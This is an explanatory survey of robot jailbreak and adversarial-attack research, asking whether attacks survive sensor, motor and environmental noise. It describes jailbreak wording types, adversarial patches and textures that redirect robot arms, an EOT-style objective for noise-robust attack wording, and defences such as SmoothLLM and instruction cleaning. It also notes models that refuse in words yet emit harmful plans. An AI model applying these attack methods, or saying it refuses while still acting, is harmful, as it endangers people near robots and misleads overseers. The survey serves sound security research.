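# Do text jailbreaks survive execution by a physical robot?

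## How an instruction becomes motion, and where noise enters

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer the text it receives. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with injuring someone. A text-level jailbreak is a wording that makes a model carry out a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. With a chatbot, the result is more text, but since about 2022 engineers have also connected language models to robots, so that people can direct an arm or a walking machine in ordinary language. A jailbreak against such a robot does physical harm only if the words reach the model, the model turns them into something the robot can do, and the motors carry it out in a room that may have changed in the meantime.

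All of these steps vary from one try to the next. Execution noise is the part of that variation the attacker does not control, and it comes from sensors, motors, the surroundings and the model's random sampling. Noise makes many harmless tasks fail, so it might make attacks fail too. Attenuation is a fall in the chance or severity of harm because of noise, and amplification is a rise. For example, a gripper that slips while carrying a knife past someone can cause harm that nobody planned. Which effect is larger probably depends on the stage and on how the robot works.

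### One command, two designs

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the cup on the plate.

In one design, an LLM planner turns the instruction into a plan, or into code, that calls skills engineers programmed beforehand. *POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of jailbreaks against robots of this kind, traces this same command through the system. A microphone records the sentence and a speech recogniser transcribes it. A camera records colour and depth, and an object detector turns the image into a text list of objects, here including a plate and a cup. The language model receives the transcript, the list and a few worked examples, and writes three lines: grasp the cup, move to 5 cm over the plate, open the gripper. A checker filters out lines that do not fit the required format, and an action generator converts the rest into shifts and rotations of the arm. The language model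 never receives the image, so if the detector misses the cup, the model plans from a list without it.

Some planners write the whole program in advance. Others pick one skill, check the result and pick the next. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Blindfold attack, describes a loop of this kind, running from perception to action and back until the robot reaches its goal. The design is current. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model whose advertised features include "tool orchestration", which is a planner's task.

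The other design has no separate planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Google DeepMind's newest is a VLA too, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced in November. For the cup, a VLA takes the current image and the sentence and outputs a short run of movements, an action chunk. The arm carries out the first few, the camera takes a new image, and the model computes another chunk from the new image and the same old sentence. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this down as a recursion, which in slightly simplified notation is

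s(k+1) = F( s(k), first m movements of Π(τ, g(s(k))) )

Here s(k) is the physical state at step k, g turns that state into what the robot observes, Π is the VLA, τ is the instruction and F is the physics of the arm and table. τ has no step number because the instruction stays the same throughout. This is closed-loop control, in which each action changes what the robot observes next, and so its next action. This one recursion has to produce reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying, aligning and releasing, and nothing in it marks where one phase ends and the next begins.

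The main difference for security is that a planner produces a plan that a person or a program can inspect before anything moves, while a VLA usually doesn't. This difference is less clear in hybrid systems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs, describes systems in which a language model calls a VLA as one skill among others and can retry it when it fails. In such a robot, the sentence about the cup may pass through the planner first, and the VLA then acts on whatever wording the planner gives it.

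### What gets called a jailbreak

Robot papers use the word loosely, and some of what they report under it involves no refusal at all.

Overcoming a refusal requires a model that can refuse, which in practice mostly means an LLM planner. Even with these planners, refusal and compliance are harder to tell apart than with chatbots. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes models that decline a command in words but still output the harmful plan. A reader of the chat log might count that as a refusal, but the controller runs the plan anyway. Lu and colleagues sensibly count any response that contains robot commands as an acceptance.

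Redirecting a robot's policy does not require overcoming a refusal. Puthumanaillam and colleagues altered a small part of an instruction to put a bowl on a stove. It still read as the same instruction, but the robot put the bowl on a plate. The request was harmless, so the VLA had nothing to refuse. Such wording is called an adversarial instruction, a broader term than "jailbreak" that covers any wording altered to change a robot's behaviour, whether or not it had to overcome a refusal.

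Some harmful requests need no altered wording either. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave two VLAs ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation, each with a harmless or harmful reason for doing it. The VLA π0.5 finished 97.1% of the tasks with harmless reasons and 95.4% to 96.6% of those with harmful ones, however bluntly the reason stated the harm. Calling this a jailbreak would be misleading, because the models they tested output only movements and have no way to decline. That may change. *HazardArena* (2026), a set of matched safe and unsafe robot tasks, includes a trial of fine-tuning VLAs on demonstrations of refusal.

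A malfunction can look like safety. OpenVLA-OFT, the second VLA in Karne and Balaji's study, completed the bare task in 19 of 20 runs but failed all 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason. It failed whether the reason was harmful or harmless, because its fine-tuning had never included a sentence with a reason attached. Someone who looked only at the harmful runs would therefore record a perfect safety score. A malfunction can also look like an attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), points out that a collision looks the same whether the robot missed an obstacle by ordinary error or because an attacker made it do so. Only a comparison with harmless instructions of similar length and difficulty can distinguish the effect of an attack or a defence from a malfunction.

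### Where the noise gets in

The table follows the cup from the spoken sentence to the plate. The microphone drops out when the user types.

| Stage | Source of noise | What can happen to the cup | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Microphone, room sound, speech recogniser | "Cup" becomes "cap" | Before the model, in both designs |
| Seeing | Camera, lighting, objects in the way | The cup goes missing, or its position is 2 cm off | Planner: each time it looks. VLA: every chunk |
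| Choosing | Random sampling inside the model | The same sentence yields another plan, another path or a refusal | Planner: each time it writes. VLA: every chunk, if the model samples |
| Moving | Motors, calibration, gripper | The fingers close beside the handle | During every movement |
| Touching | Friction, weight, contact | The cup tips or slips | Mostly at grasp and release |
| Surroundings | Moving objects and people | Someone shifts the plate or reaches across | At any point after the last look |

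The last row deserves more attention than robot security papers usually give it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists changing interaction with people, uncertain sensing and incomplete knowledge among the things that separate embodied agents from purely digital ones. A passerby may spoil an attack by blocking the arm, or may become its victim.

Noise at one stage carries into the next. A 2 cm error in the cup's position leads to a bad grasp, the bad grasp knocks the cup over, and the camera then records a cup lying on its side. A planner that receives no new images continues with a plan for an upright cup. A VLA can correct or worsen the error in its next chunk of actions.

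Experimenters often remove some of this noise on purpose. Lu and colleagues switched off random sampling so that a model would give the same plan every time. When Huang and colleagues moved their attack from a simulator to a real arm, they gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that perception failures would not dominate the results. Both choices make sense for studying whether a language model will plan something harmful, but they make a high success rate weak evidence that attacks withstand noise, because much of the noise was absent. The problem is worse in a deterministic simulation with every random seed fixed, because each rerun repeats the same run and adds no new evidence.

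### Counting success stage by stage

A single success rate cannot show where an attack weakens. Liu and colleagues say an attack through the user's instruction must meet three conditions: the model accepts the intent, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot can carry out the plan. Many attacks meet the first condition but fail later because an object is out of reach, a collision limit blocks the motion, or the robot lacks the skill. Liu and colleagues argue that counting "did not refuse" as physical success systematically overestimates the risk.

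Their survey defines two rates over the same N test tasks. Write G for the attacker's goal:

P-ASR = (number of tasks whose plan satisfies G) / N

E-ASR = (number of tasks whose final physical state satisfies G) / N

P-ASR is the attack success rate at the planning layer, and E-ASR is the rate at the execution layer. The gap between planning and execution is P-ASR − E-ASR. The survey calls E-ASR / P-ASR a coarse transfer ratio. More generally, a transfer ratio is the success rate at a later stage divided by the rate at an earlier one, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which two stages it compares.

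The ratio is indeed coarse, because nothing in the two formulas requires the tasks counted in E-ASR to be among those counted in P-ASR. A robot can reach the attacker's goal by accident after a plan that missed it, and with enough such accidents the ratio would exceed 1. The execution-layer formula also depends only on the final state. An arm that strikes someone and returns to rest may leave every object where it belongs, so the definition of G has to include the blow.

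Harmless plans fail too, so a ratio below 1 does not show that attacks in particular lose force, either. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a system called ViLaIn that turns instructions into formal planning problems. At least 99% of its problems had correct syntax, but in its hardest domain only 58% led to a plan that a checking program would accept. These failures occurred before any robot moved. If harmless and harmful instructions fail at the same rate between two stages, the loss is not specific to attacks.

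Lu and colleagues' paper and the Blindfold study use the abbreviations "ASR" and "TSR" differently. In Lu and colleagues' paper, "ASR" stands for both attack success rate and automatic speech recognition, and "TSR", task success rate, refers to harmless tasks. Their acceptance rate is the share of harmful instructions that the system does not refuse, including cases where the model silently substitutes a harmless plan. Their execution success rate is the share of all harmful instructions that yield an executable harmful plan. A panel of LLM judges scores each plan from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a success, whether or not a robot carries out the plan. In the Blindfold study, "ASR" is the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, and "TSR" is the share of those successful attacks that the robot carries out to the intended effect. A TSR of 50% there means half of all attacks if the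 ASR is 100%, but a twentieth of them if the ASR is 10%.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use another pair of measures, the bypass rate and the hazard success rate. Both are shares of all unsafe episodes, so they are easy to compare. In their household simulator, with the 2024 model GPT-4o as planner, one guard that screened the text of the instruction let 40% of attacks through, and the hazard occurred in 20% of all unsafe episodes.

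An invented example shows how far the labels can drift apart. Take 1,000 harmful instructions. The planner accepts 80% of them, which leaves 800. Of these, 70% produce an executable harmful plan, which leaves 560. The robot physically completes 60% of those plans, which leaves 336. So the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%. The same trial would appear in three papers like this:

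| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, Lu and colleagues | Accepted / all | 80% |
| Execution success rate, Lu and colleagues | Executable harmful plans / all | 56% |
| "ASR", Huang and colleagues | Past the safeguards / all | 80% |
| "TSR", Huang and colleagues | Carried out / past the safeguards | 42% |
| P-ASR, Liu and colleagues | Plans that satisfy the goal / all | 56% |
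| E-ASR, Liu and colleagues | Final states that satisfy the goal / all | 34% |

The transfer ratio is 0.70 from acceptance to plan and 0.60 from plan to physical act, which multiply to 0.42 from acceptance to physical act. The multiplication is exact only because each percentage is measured on the instructions that passed the previous step. Multiplying an acceptance rate from one study by a completion rate from another requires assuming that instructions that get past a refusal are as easy to carry out as any others, and there is little reason to believe that.

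Even when the arithmetic is right, the 34% figure measures only how often the robot does what the attacker wanted on one try, and leaves out harm the attacker did not intend. In the example, 224 executable plans fail in the physical world, and some of those failures will involve a dropped knife or a spilled pan. If one in ten hurts someone or breaks something, that adds about 22 cases and raises the total to 36%. Some of the 240 accepted instructions without an executable plan can also cause harm, because a faulty plan may run for several steps before it fails.

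The figure also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would succeed at least once about 71% of the time. But they seldom are, since a planner with random sampling turned off that refuses a sentence once will refuse it every time in the same scene.

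## What happened when adversarial images left the computer

Researchers tested physical attacks on image models years before they tried jailbreaks on robots, so the record of how noise affects attacks is longer for images. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker sets every pixel in the file, but if the image is printed, the printer, the light and the camera all change the pixels before the model receives them. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, describes two steps that only physical attacks go through. Manufacture turns the pattern into an object, and re-sampling turns the object back into pixels through a camera. Either step can lose part of the pattern.

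### Printed and photographed

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered images to fool Inception v3, a classifier that gives each whole image one label. They printed the original and altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and without precisely controlling the distance or angle. Software then cropped each image from the photograph and passed it to the classifier. They did nothing to help the alterations survive being printed and photographed, so an attacker who planned for the camera could do at least as well.

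Their measure was the destruction rate:

d = (attacks that worked in the file but failed in the photograph) / (attacks that worked in the file)

An attack worked if the classifier labelled the original image correctly and the altered version wrongly. The transfer ratio, 1 − d, is the share of attacks that worked on the image file and still worked on a photograph of it. Each cell of the table gives d for a sample of 102 randomly chosen images. The column headings give the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

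| How the attack altered the image | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coarse step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Many fine steps | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Many fine steps towards the least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Printing destroyed between an eighth and nine tenths of the attacks, depending on how they were made. It destroyed most of those that relied on the most finely targeted changes, while coarse, strong changes mostly survived. Simulated distortions had a similar effect. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the first two kinds of attack, while blur, added noise and image compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the finely tuned ones.

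Kurakin and colleagues also selected attacks that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence before printing, the ones an attacker would naturally choose. Among coarse attacks, these survived printing better than randomly chosen ones. But among attacks made in many fine steps, with changes of up to 16 levels, printing destroyed 60.0% of the confident ones and 40.4% of the random ones. Their explanation is that the fine methods reach high confidence by fitting pixels to one another with a precision that a camera doesn't preserve.

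The destruction rate counts only the attacks that printing undid, and leaves out images the classifier got wrong only after printing. For the coarse attack at 16 levels, printing destroyed one attack in eight, yet the classifier was right on 36.3% of the altered images in the file and 36.4% in the photographs. Roughly as many images must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so printing barely hurt an attacker who wanted a mistake of any kind.

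### Distance, angle and the stop sign

Kurakin and colleagues pointed the camera more or less straight at the page, but a car's distance and angle to a road sign change as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether attacks survive those changes in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. (This is not the Lu who studied robot jailbreaks.) They attacked YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a larger scene and draw a box around each. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. For an attack made in many fine steps, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. They suggested that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

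Their own table suggests that altering the signs made little difference at 1.5 m because YOLO already missed most unaltered signs at that distance. It detected 65% of the unaltered signs at 0.5 m but only 28% at 1.5 m, while its rate for altered signs was 29% at 0.5 m and 27% at 1.5 m. One attack, built by Lu and colleagues against a sign classifier, used a coarser pattern and became more effective with distance. YOLO detected those signs 70% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 m and only 23% as often at 1.5 m. That result is weak evidence because it rests on 30 signs, but it fits Kurakin and colleagues' finding that coarse patterns survive better outside the computer.

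They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign, put a camera on a car's windscreen and drove towards the sign several times with the detector running. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest, and they attributed those two mistakes mostly to ordinary error.

In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) examined another team's signs, which had fooled a classifier from many positions. Two standard detectors found every sign in the published photographs. Lu and colleagues attributed the different result to the original test, which had cropped each photograph around the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw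 its own box around the sign and does so imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box shifts slightly each time.

These are good reasons to distrust a test on cropped images, but weaker reasons to think detectors are safe, because neither study tested a pattern built to fool a detector from many positions. The group conceded this, claiming only that nobody had yet made such a pattern.

### Optimising for the average view

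Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did make patterns that work from many positions, though against a classifier. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises an attack for its average success over a range of distortions instead of for one exact input. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

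E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

T is the range of distortions the attacker expects, such as rotation, camera noise, and changes in distance or lighting, and t is one of them. t(x′) is the altered image as the camera might capture it. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to y, the wrong label the attacker wants. E is the average over many draws of t. In the second term, x is the original image, d measures how different the two images look after the same distortion, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying inconspicuous relative to succeeding.

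Suppose there are ten equally likely viewing angles. Pattern A gets the wrong label with probability 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from each of the other nine angles. Pattern B gets it with probability 0.60 from every angle. An attacker who optimises for the front view picks A. If both patterns are equally conspicuous, an attacker who uses EOT picks B, because the average of log P is about −0.51 for B and −2.70 for A. The logarithm heavily penalises near-certain failure at any angle, so the search favours patterns that work moderately well from all of them.

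Athalye and colleagues first tested 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random distortions, and the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 computer-rendered objects with altered surface colours, the average was 83.4%, and results varied much more between objects. They then added the printer's colour errors to the distortions in T, 3D-printed two objects, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints.

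| Printed object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, meant to pass for a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, meant to pass for an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. Two objects are a small sample, but they showed that an attack can survive noise from viewpoint and printing. The alterations were more visible, however, because surviving a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger alteration.

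Noise kept the attacker from getting the intended label in 41% of the photographs of the baseball, but most of those were still misclassified. Of all the photographs, the classifier labeled only 10% correctly and gave 31% a different wrong label.

### How much a printed patch loses

The loss from printing has not gone away since. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured it for adversarial patches, small patterned squares that leave the rest of the image alone. They used five objects (a car 33 cm long, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) and two detectors, with one attack for each. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence that the object was there was 0.97. Pasting the patch into the image file cut it to 0.66. Printing the same patch and sticking it on the object cut it only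 to 0.90. The share of the effect that survived was

(0.97 − 0.90) / (0.97 − 0.66) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23

or a little under a quarter.

Individual results varied a lot around the average. With the detector YOLOv3, the printed patch on the cup kept about half its effect. Confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.24 with the digital patch, and 0.58 with the printed one. The printed patch on the potted plant raised confidence above its level with no patch. A drop in confidence also doesn't always prevent detection. A detector set to report anything above 0.5 would report an object scored at 0.66 as well as one scored at 0.90.

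Biton and colleagues looked for causes with three different cameras. One cause was colour reproduction. Even with an industrial printer costing about $35,000, 99.34% of the pixels in a printed patch differed from those in the file. Another was the scene itself, since photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart differed in 78.26% of their pixels. Both figures exaggerate the differences because they count even the smallest change in a pixel. The size of the largest change is more informative. It averaged 221 brightness levels out of 255 between file and print, and 75 between one photograph and the next. Colour reproduction was probably the bigger problem, though no experiment separated the two effects on confidence.

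The next experiment optimised the patch under real lighting and through a real camera instead of modelling their effects. A projector cast the patch onto the object, a camera recorded the result, and software adjusted the patch and projected it again. With one lens, YOLOv3's confidence in the stop sign fell to 0, compared with 1.00 for the printed patch. Its confidence in the car fell to 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the printed patch. The method needs a stationary target and a clear line of sight, and it works best on a pale surface. Still, the results suggest that much of the loss in effectiveness comes from optimising an attack in one setting and using it in another, and that an attacker who can optimise on the real scene avoids that loss.

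The attack was more effective at greater distance. Across 81 runs against the car, the median fall in the detector's confidence was under 1% at 0.5 m and about 77% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack was strongest where distance had already brought the detector close to failing.

### From a fooled frame to a changed action

A car or robot acts on a series of images, so a single misread frame may not affect what it does. Lu and colleagues argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would protect a car from their altered stop signs, because each attack worked only from a narrow range of distances. Their drive-by test is consistent with that argument, but it tested only the detector. A person was driving, so the test couldn't show whether an automated car would have braked.

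Voting across frames suppresses an attack that usually fails but strengthens one that usually works. In a majority vote over five frames, assumed independent for simplicity, an attack that fools 20% of frames wins about 6% of the time, while one that fools 82%, the printed turtle's rate, wins about 96% of the time. Real frames are not independent. Lu and colleagues noticed that the detector's ordinary errors were "quite random" while adversarial effects were "quite consistent", so voting is better at removing the ordinary errors.

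A second viewpoint can also help, because the attacker then has to fool both at once. When Biton and colleagues took the higher confidence from the two lenses of a stereo camera, the detector's confidence in the car under the projected patch was 0.59 instead of 0.16. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of patches against VLAs, explains that a real robot also partly compensates for bad decisions, because it smooths the arm's path and has some mechanical redundancy. In simulation, the model's output drives the arm almost directly, so a bad output ruins the task sooner.

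### Patches and textures in front of robot arms

Several groups have now attacked VLAs this way, but "physical" has two meanings in this literature. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the columns headed "Physical" describe patches optimised on footage of real robots and then tested in LIBERO, a simulator. One VLA completed 98.25% of its tasks there with no patch, 5.75% with a patch optimised on simulated footage and 40.25% with a patch optimised on real footage. These results show how much weaker an attack becomes when the patch is optimised on a different kind of image from those it is tested on. Separate trials on a real robot covered three tasks with a few repeats, and the robot failed every time the patch was present.

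*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of column and adds a useful control, an ordinary, unoptimised picture in place of the adversarial patch. The VLA failed 23.5% of simulated tasks with nothing added to the scene and 39.5% with the ordinary picture. Part of an attack's apparent success can therefore come from the mere presence of an unfamiliar object.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between simulated and real arms. The researchers altered the surface colours of the object the robot had to pick up, 3D-printed the objects, and ran 100 trials of each task on a Franka arm, with flat patches for comparison. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, instead mounted a printed patch 18 cm square on a stand in the workspace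 and ran two tasks, each 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. In the table, failure means the robot did not complete its task.

| Attack | Failures in simulation | Failures on a physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat patch, Chen and colleagues | 100%, falling to 63–67% when the camera or the object turns | 41–51%, or 50–57% with EOT |
| Altered object surface, Chen and colleagues | 81–88% when the camera or the object turns or moves | 67–68% |
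| Flat patch facing the camera, Wang and colleagues | 81% on average | 88% and 92% |

On the real arm, Chen and colleagues' flat patch caused failures at 40% to 50% of its best simulated rate, and the altered surface at about three quarters of its best simulated rate. A pattern wrapped around the object stays in view when the object turns, while a flat patch may not. EOT helped the flat patch by only 6 to 9 percentage points, much less than the printed turtle might suggest. All these figures include failures the arm would have had without the attack.

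The real arm probably didn't amplify the effect of Wang and colleagues' patch, although it failed more often under attack than the simulated arm did. Without the patch, the real arm already failed 28% of the time on one task and 42% on the other, so the patch added 60 and 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that OpenVLA, the model Wang and colleagues used, fails about 24% of the simulator's tasks without an attack, so the patch added roughly 57 points there, about the same as on the real arm. The patch also faced a fixed overhead camera from a rigid stand, which removes most of the noise from changing viewpoints.

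These trials all counted any failed task as a success for the attacker. Making the robot do a specific different task is harder. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), attackers put a printed patch on the wall to make a robot arm pick up a watch when its instruction was to pick up a toy bee. They had included perspective shifts and colour correction in the optimisation, much as in EOT. The arm took the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch made with a simpler method. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With no patch and an instruction to pick up the watch, the arm succeeded in 14 of 15 trials.

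### What carries over to typed instructions

In their survey, Wang and colleagues write the input that a physical attack delivers to a model as

x + R(M(δ), c)

where x is the ordinary image, δ the pattern in the file, M the manufacturing step, c the conditions in the room and R the re-sampling by the camera. For a typed instruction, M and R drop out. The software receives exactly the characters the attacker typed, so the three quarters of the effect that Biton and colleagues' patches lost in printing has no counterpart. Some loss can come back if the attacker has to speak the instruction, or put it on a sign for the camera to pick up.

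A jailbreak's wording may survive outside the computer better than an adversarial image's pixels. Fine adversarial patterns are fragile because they depend on detail that people don't notice and that printers and cameras aren't designed to preserve. An instruction in ordinary language works through its meaning, which a speech recogniser is supposed to preserve. A jailbreak that depends on an exact string of odd characters is closer to the fine pixel patterns that printing destroyed in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. This is an analogy and not a measurement, but it suggests that the attack with the best score in a chat window may not be the one that still works when spoken into a microphone.

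An attack can still fail further down the system, whether it arrives as text or as an image. The planner may sample a different plan, the gripper may slip, or someone may move the plate. With a VLA, the instruction stays fixed while the camera image changes at every chunk, so an adversarial instruction has to keep working with images the attacker never saw. The robot's errors may also build up from one step to the next. Most jailbreak trials aim at a particular act, which makes them more like the toy bee and the watch than like the broken tasks. A high failure rate under a patch is therefore a poor guide to how often a jailbroken robot would do what its attacker asked.

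An attacker can also borrow the idea behind EOT. Let τ be the wording, let n be one draw of everything that varies (the scene, the model's sampling, the motors), and let H(τ, n) be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker then wants the τ that maximises

E[ H(τ, n) ], with n drawn from the noise the attacker expects

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them by tiny amounts the way one adjusts pixels. Physical trials are also slow, but a simulator can stand in for the robot. The printed turtle shows that an approximate model of the noise can be good enough, while the patches optimised on the wrong kind of footage show that a poor model can fail. Rewording also cannot prevent every loss. If the arm cannot reach the object, H is 0 whatever the attacker types.

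## Whether the wording reaches the model intact

A typed instruction reaches the model unchanged, but an attacker without access to the keyboard has to speak to the robot or leave a written sign in view of its camera. The speech recogniser can then transcribe the words wrongly, or the model can misread the sign. How much these errors weaken an attack depends largely on how much of its wording has to arrive exactly.

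### Exact strings and ordinary sentences

Some text jailbreaks include a string of characters that is meaningless to people. A search program finds the string by testing candidates on a particular model, and the string works because of how that model processes those exact characters. Getting a few of them wrong can stop the jailbreak from working. A jailbreak written in fluent language, such as a harmful request presented as part of a story, usually still works if a word is misspelled.

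Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used this fragility to build a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of an instruction, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows how the model responds to most of them. Suppose each character has a 10% chance of changing and an attack needs 20 exact characters. The attack survives in any one copy with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, and wins a vote among five copies about 1.5% of the time. A fluent attack that works on 80% of the copies would win about 94% of the votes, so voting would strengthen it, just as voting over video frames strengthens an attack that fools most of them.

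Fluent wording is therefore the obvious counter to random character changes. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg's *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) lets us check whether it also survives a change from text to image. They gave four models 1,000 jailbreak prompts written for chatbots, first as typed text and then as black letters in an image. Each table cell gives the success rate as text, then as an image.

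| Wording | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, mostly meaningless strings | 76.4% → 4.9% | 59.4% → 11.4% | 95.6% → 74.7% | 71.6% → 72.9% |
| Requests that a program rewrote in fluent language | 71.2% → 38.4% | 51.2% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 80.0% | 58.4% → 56.8% |
| Variations on human-written templates | 50.0% → 0.0% | 24.2% → 12.9% | 67.7% → 58.1% | 33.9% → 38.7% |
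| Other natural-language jailbreaks | 10.1% → 2.2% | 42.8% → 21.0% | 82.8% → 73.7% | 39.3% → 37.5% |

Fluent attacks tended to keep more of their success than meaningless strings when moved from text to an image, though not consistently. On Claude and Mistral, the meaningless strings lost a larger share of their success than any other kind of wording. On GPT-4o, they kept only 6% of their success, while the rewritten requests kept 54%. But the templates, which are also readable, kept none of theirs on GPT-4o, and Qwen followed the meaningless strings as often from an image as from text.

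Misreading can't explain all of the loss. Across all prompts, GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed versions and 6% to 8% of the images. Enlarging the letters from 10 pixels to 28, an easily readable size, made no real difference, so GPT-4o was probably refusing more often when the request came as a picture.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also degraded the images. Added pixel noise, which had helped to ruin Kurakin and colleagues' finely tuned adversarial images, barely affected written text. The attack's success rate went from 74.5% to 74.4% on Mistral and from 18.0% to 16.6% on Claude. Heavy blur cut these rates to 26.7% and 0.7%. Tilting the text by 30° roughly halved both but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Written text seems to work despite noise until the letters become hard to read, and then the success rate drops quickly.

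### Cleaning up a typed command

A robot's software can alter typed text on purpose before the model receives it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues, whose small changes to an instruction sent a bowl to the wrong place, tested five ways of doing this with the VLA π0.5 on one set of simulated tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot failed its original task and reached the attacker's goal instead.

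| Cleaning step | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardising unusual Unicode characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Tidying whitespace | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correcting spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Mapping to the nearest known task | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The last column shows how much of the robot's usual success on unaltered commands remains after cleaning. The first row is slightly uncertain because another table in the paper gives 97.9% for the same model and tasks with no cleaning. The difference between the two figures is as large as the apparent effect of the Unicode step, so that step may have done nothing. The difference is far too small to explain the effect of spelling correction.

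Cleaning up whitespace and punctuation helped only against attacks that used stray spaces or marks. Spelling correction did more because it restored the altered words. The corrector had a short vocabulary of valid verbs, objects and places for each task, and it replaced an unknown word if exactly one vocabulary word was within one or two letters of it. A general-purpose spelling checker might do worse because it has many more candidate words.

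The strongest step replaced the whole instruction with the most similar command on an approved list. The 5.8% loss in normal performance probably understates the drawback, because the benchmark's commands are the kind such a list covers. A person who wants something else gets the nearest listed task. In an example from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a request to move a mug next to a plate could become a command to put the mug on the plate.

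These figures don't measure how well attacks work under natural noise, because every cleaning step moves the text towards a standard form, whereas noise can change it in any way. The filters were also fixed, and the attacker searched for new wording against each one. The 31.8% therefore applies to an attacker who can practise on the filtered robot, and wording made for an unfiltered robot might succeed less often.

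Cleaning can complete an attack when a corrupted command resembles the wrong entry on the approved list, because the filter then gives the robot the wrong task. Puthumanaillam and colleagues rightly count this as a failure of the defence. The same mistake can happen without an attacker if, for example, the spelling vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan" and the filter changes "pan" to "pen".

### Speaking to the robot

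A speech recogniser has some of the same effect as spelling correction, because it writes down words that match the sound, in their normal spelling. An attack that depends on a misspelling would probably not survive being read aloud, because either the misspelling sounds the same as the correct spelling or the recogniser replaces it with a real word. Stray spaces and unusual Unicode characters have no sound, so they would probably be lost too.

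This is why Lu and colleagues, who studied jailbreaks of LLM planners, restricted their attacks to English words. Earlier optimised strings were mostly unpronounceable, so nobody could have used them against a robot with a voice interface. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also kept their instructions readable, but they did so to deceive a human reader, not to suit a speech recogniser.

Real words are easier to transcribe than symbols, but recognisers generally use context to choose between words that sound alike, and a list of unrelated words provides less context than a sentence. A recogniser may also replace an odd phrase with a more ordinary one.

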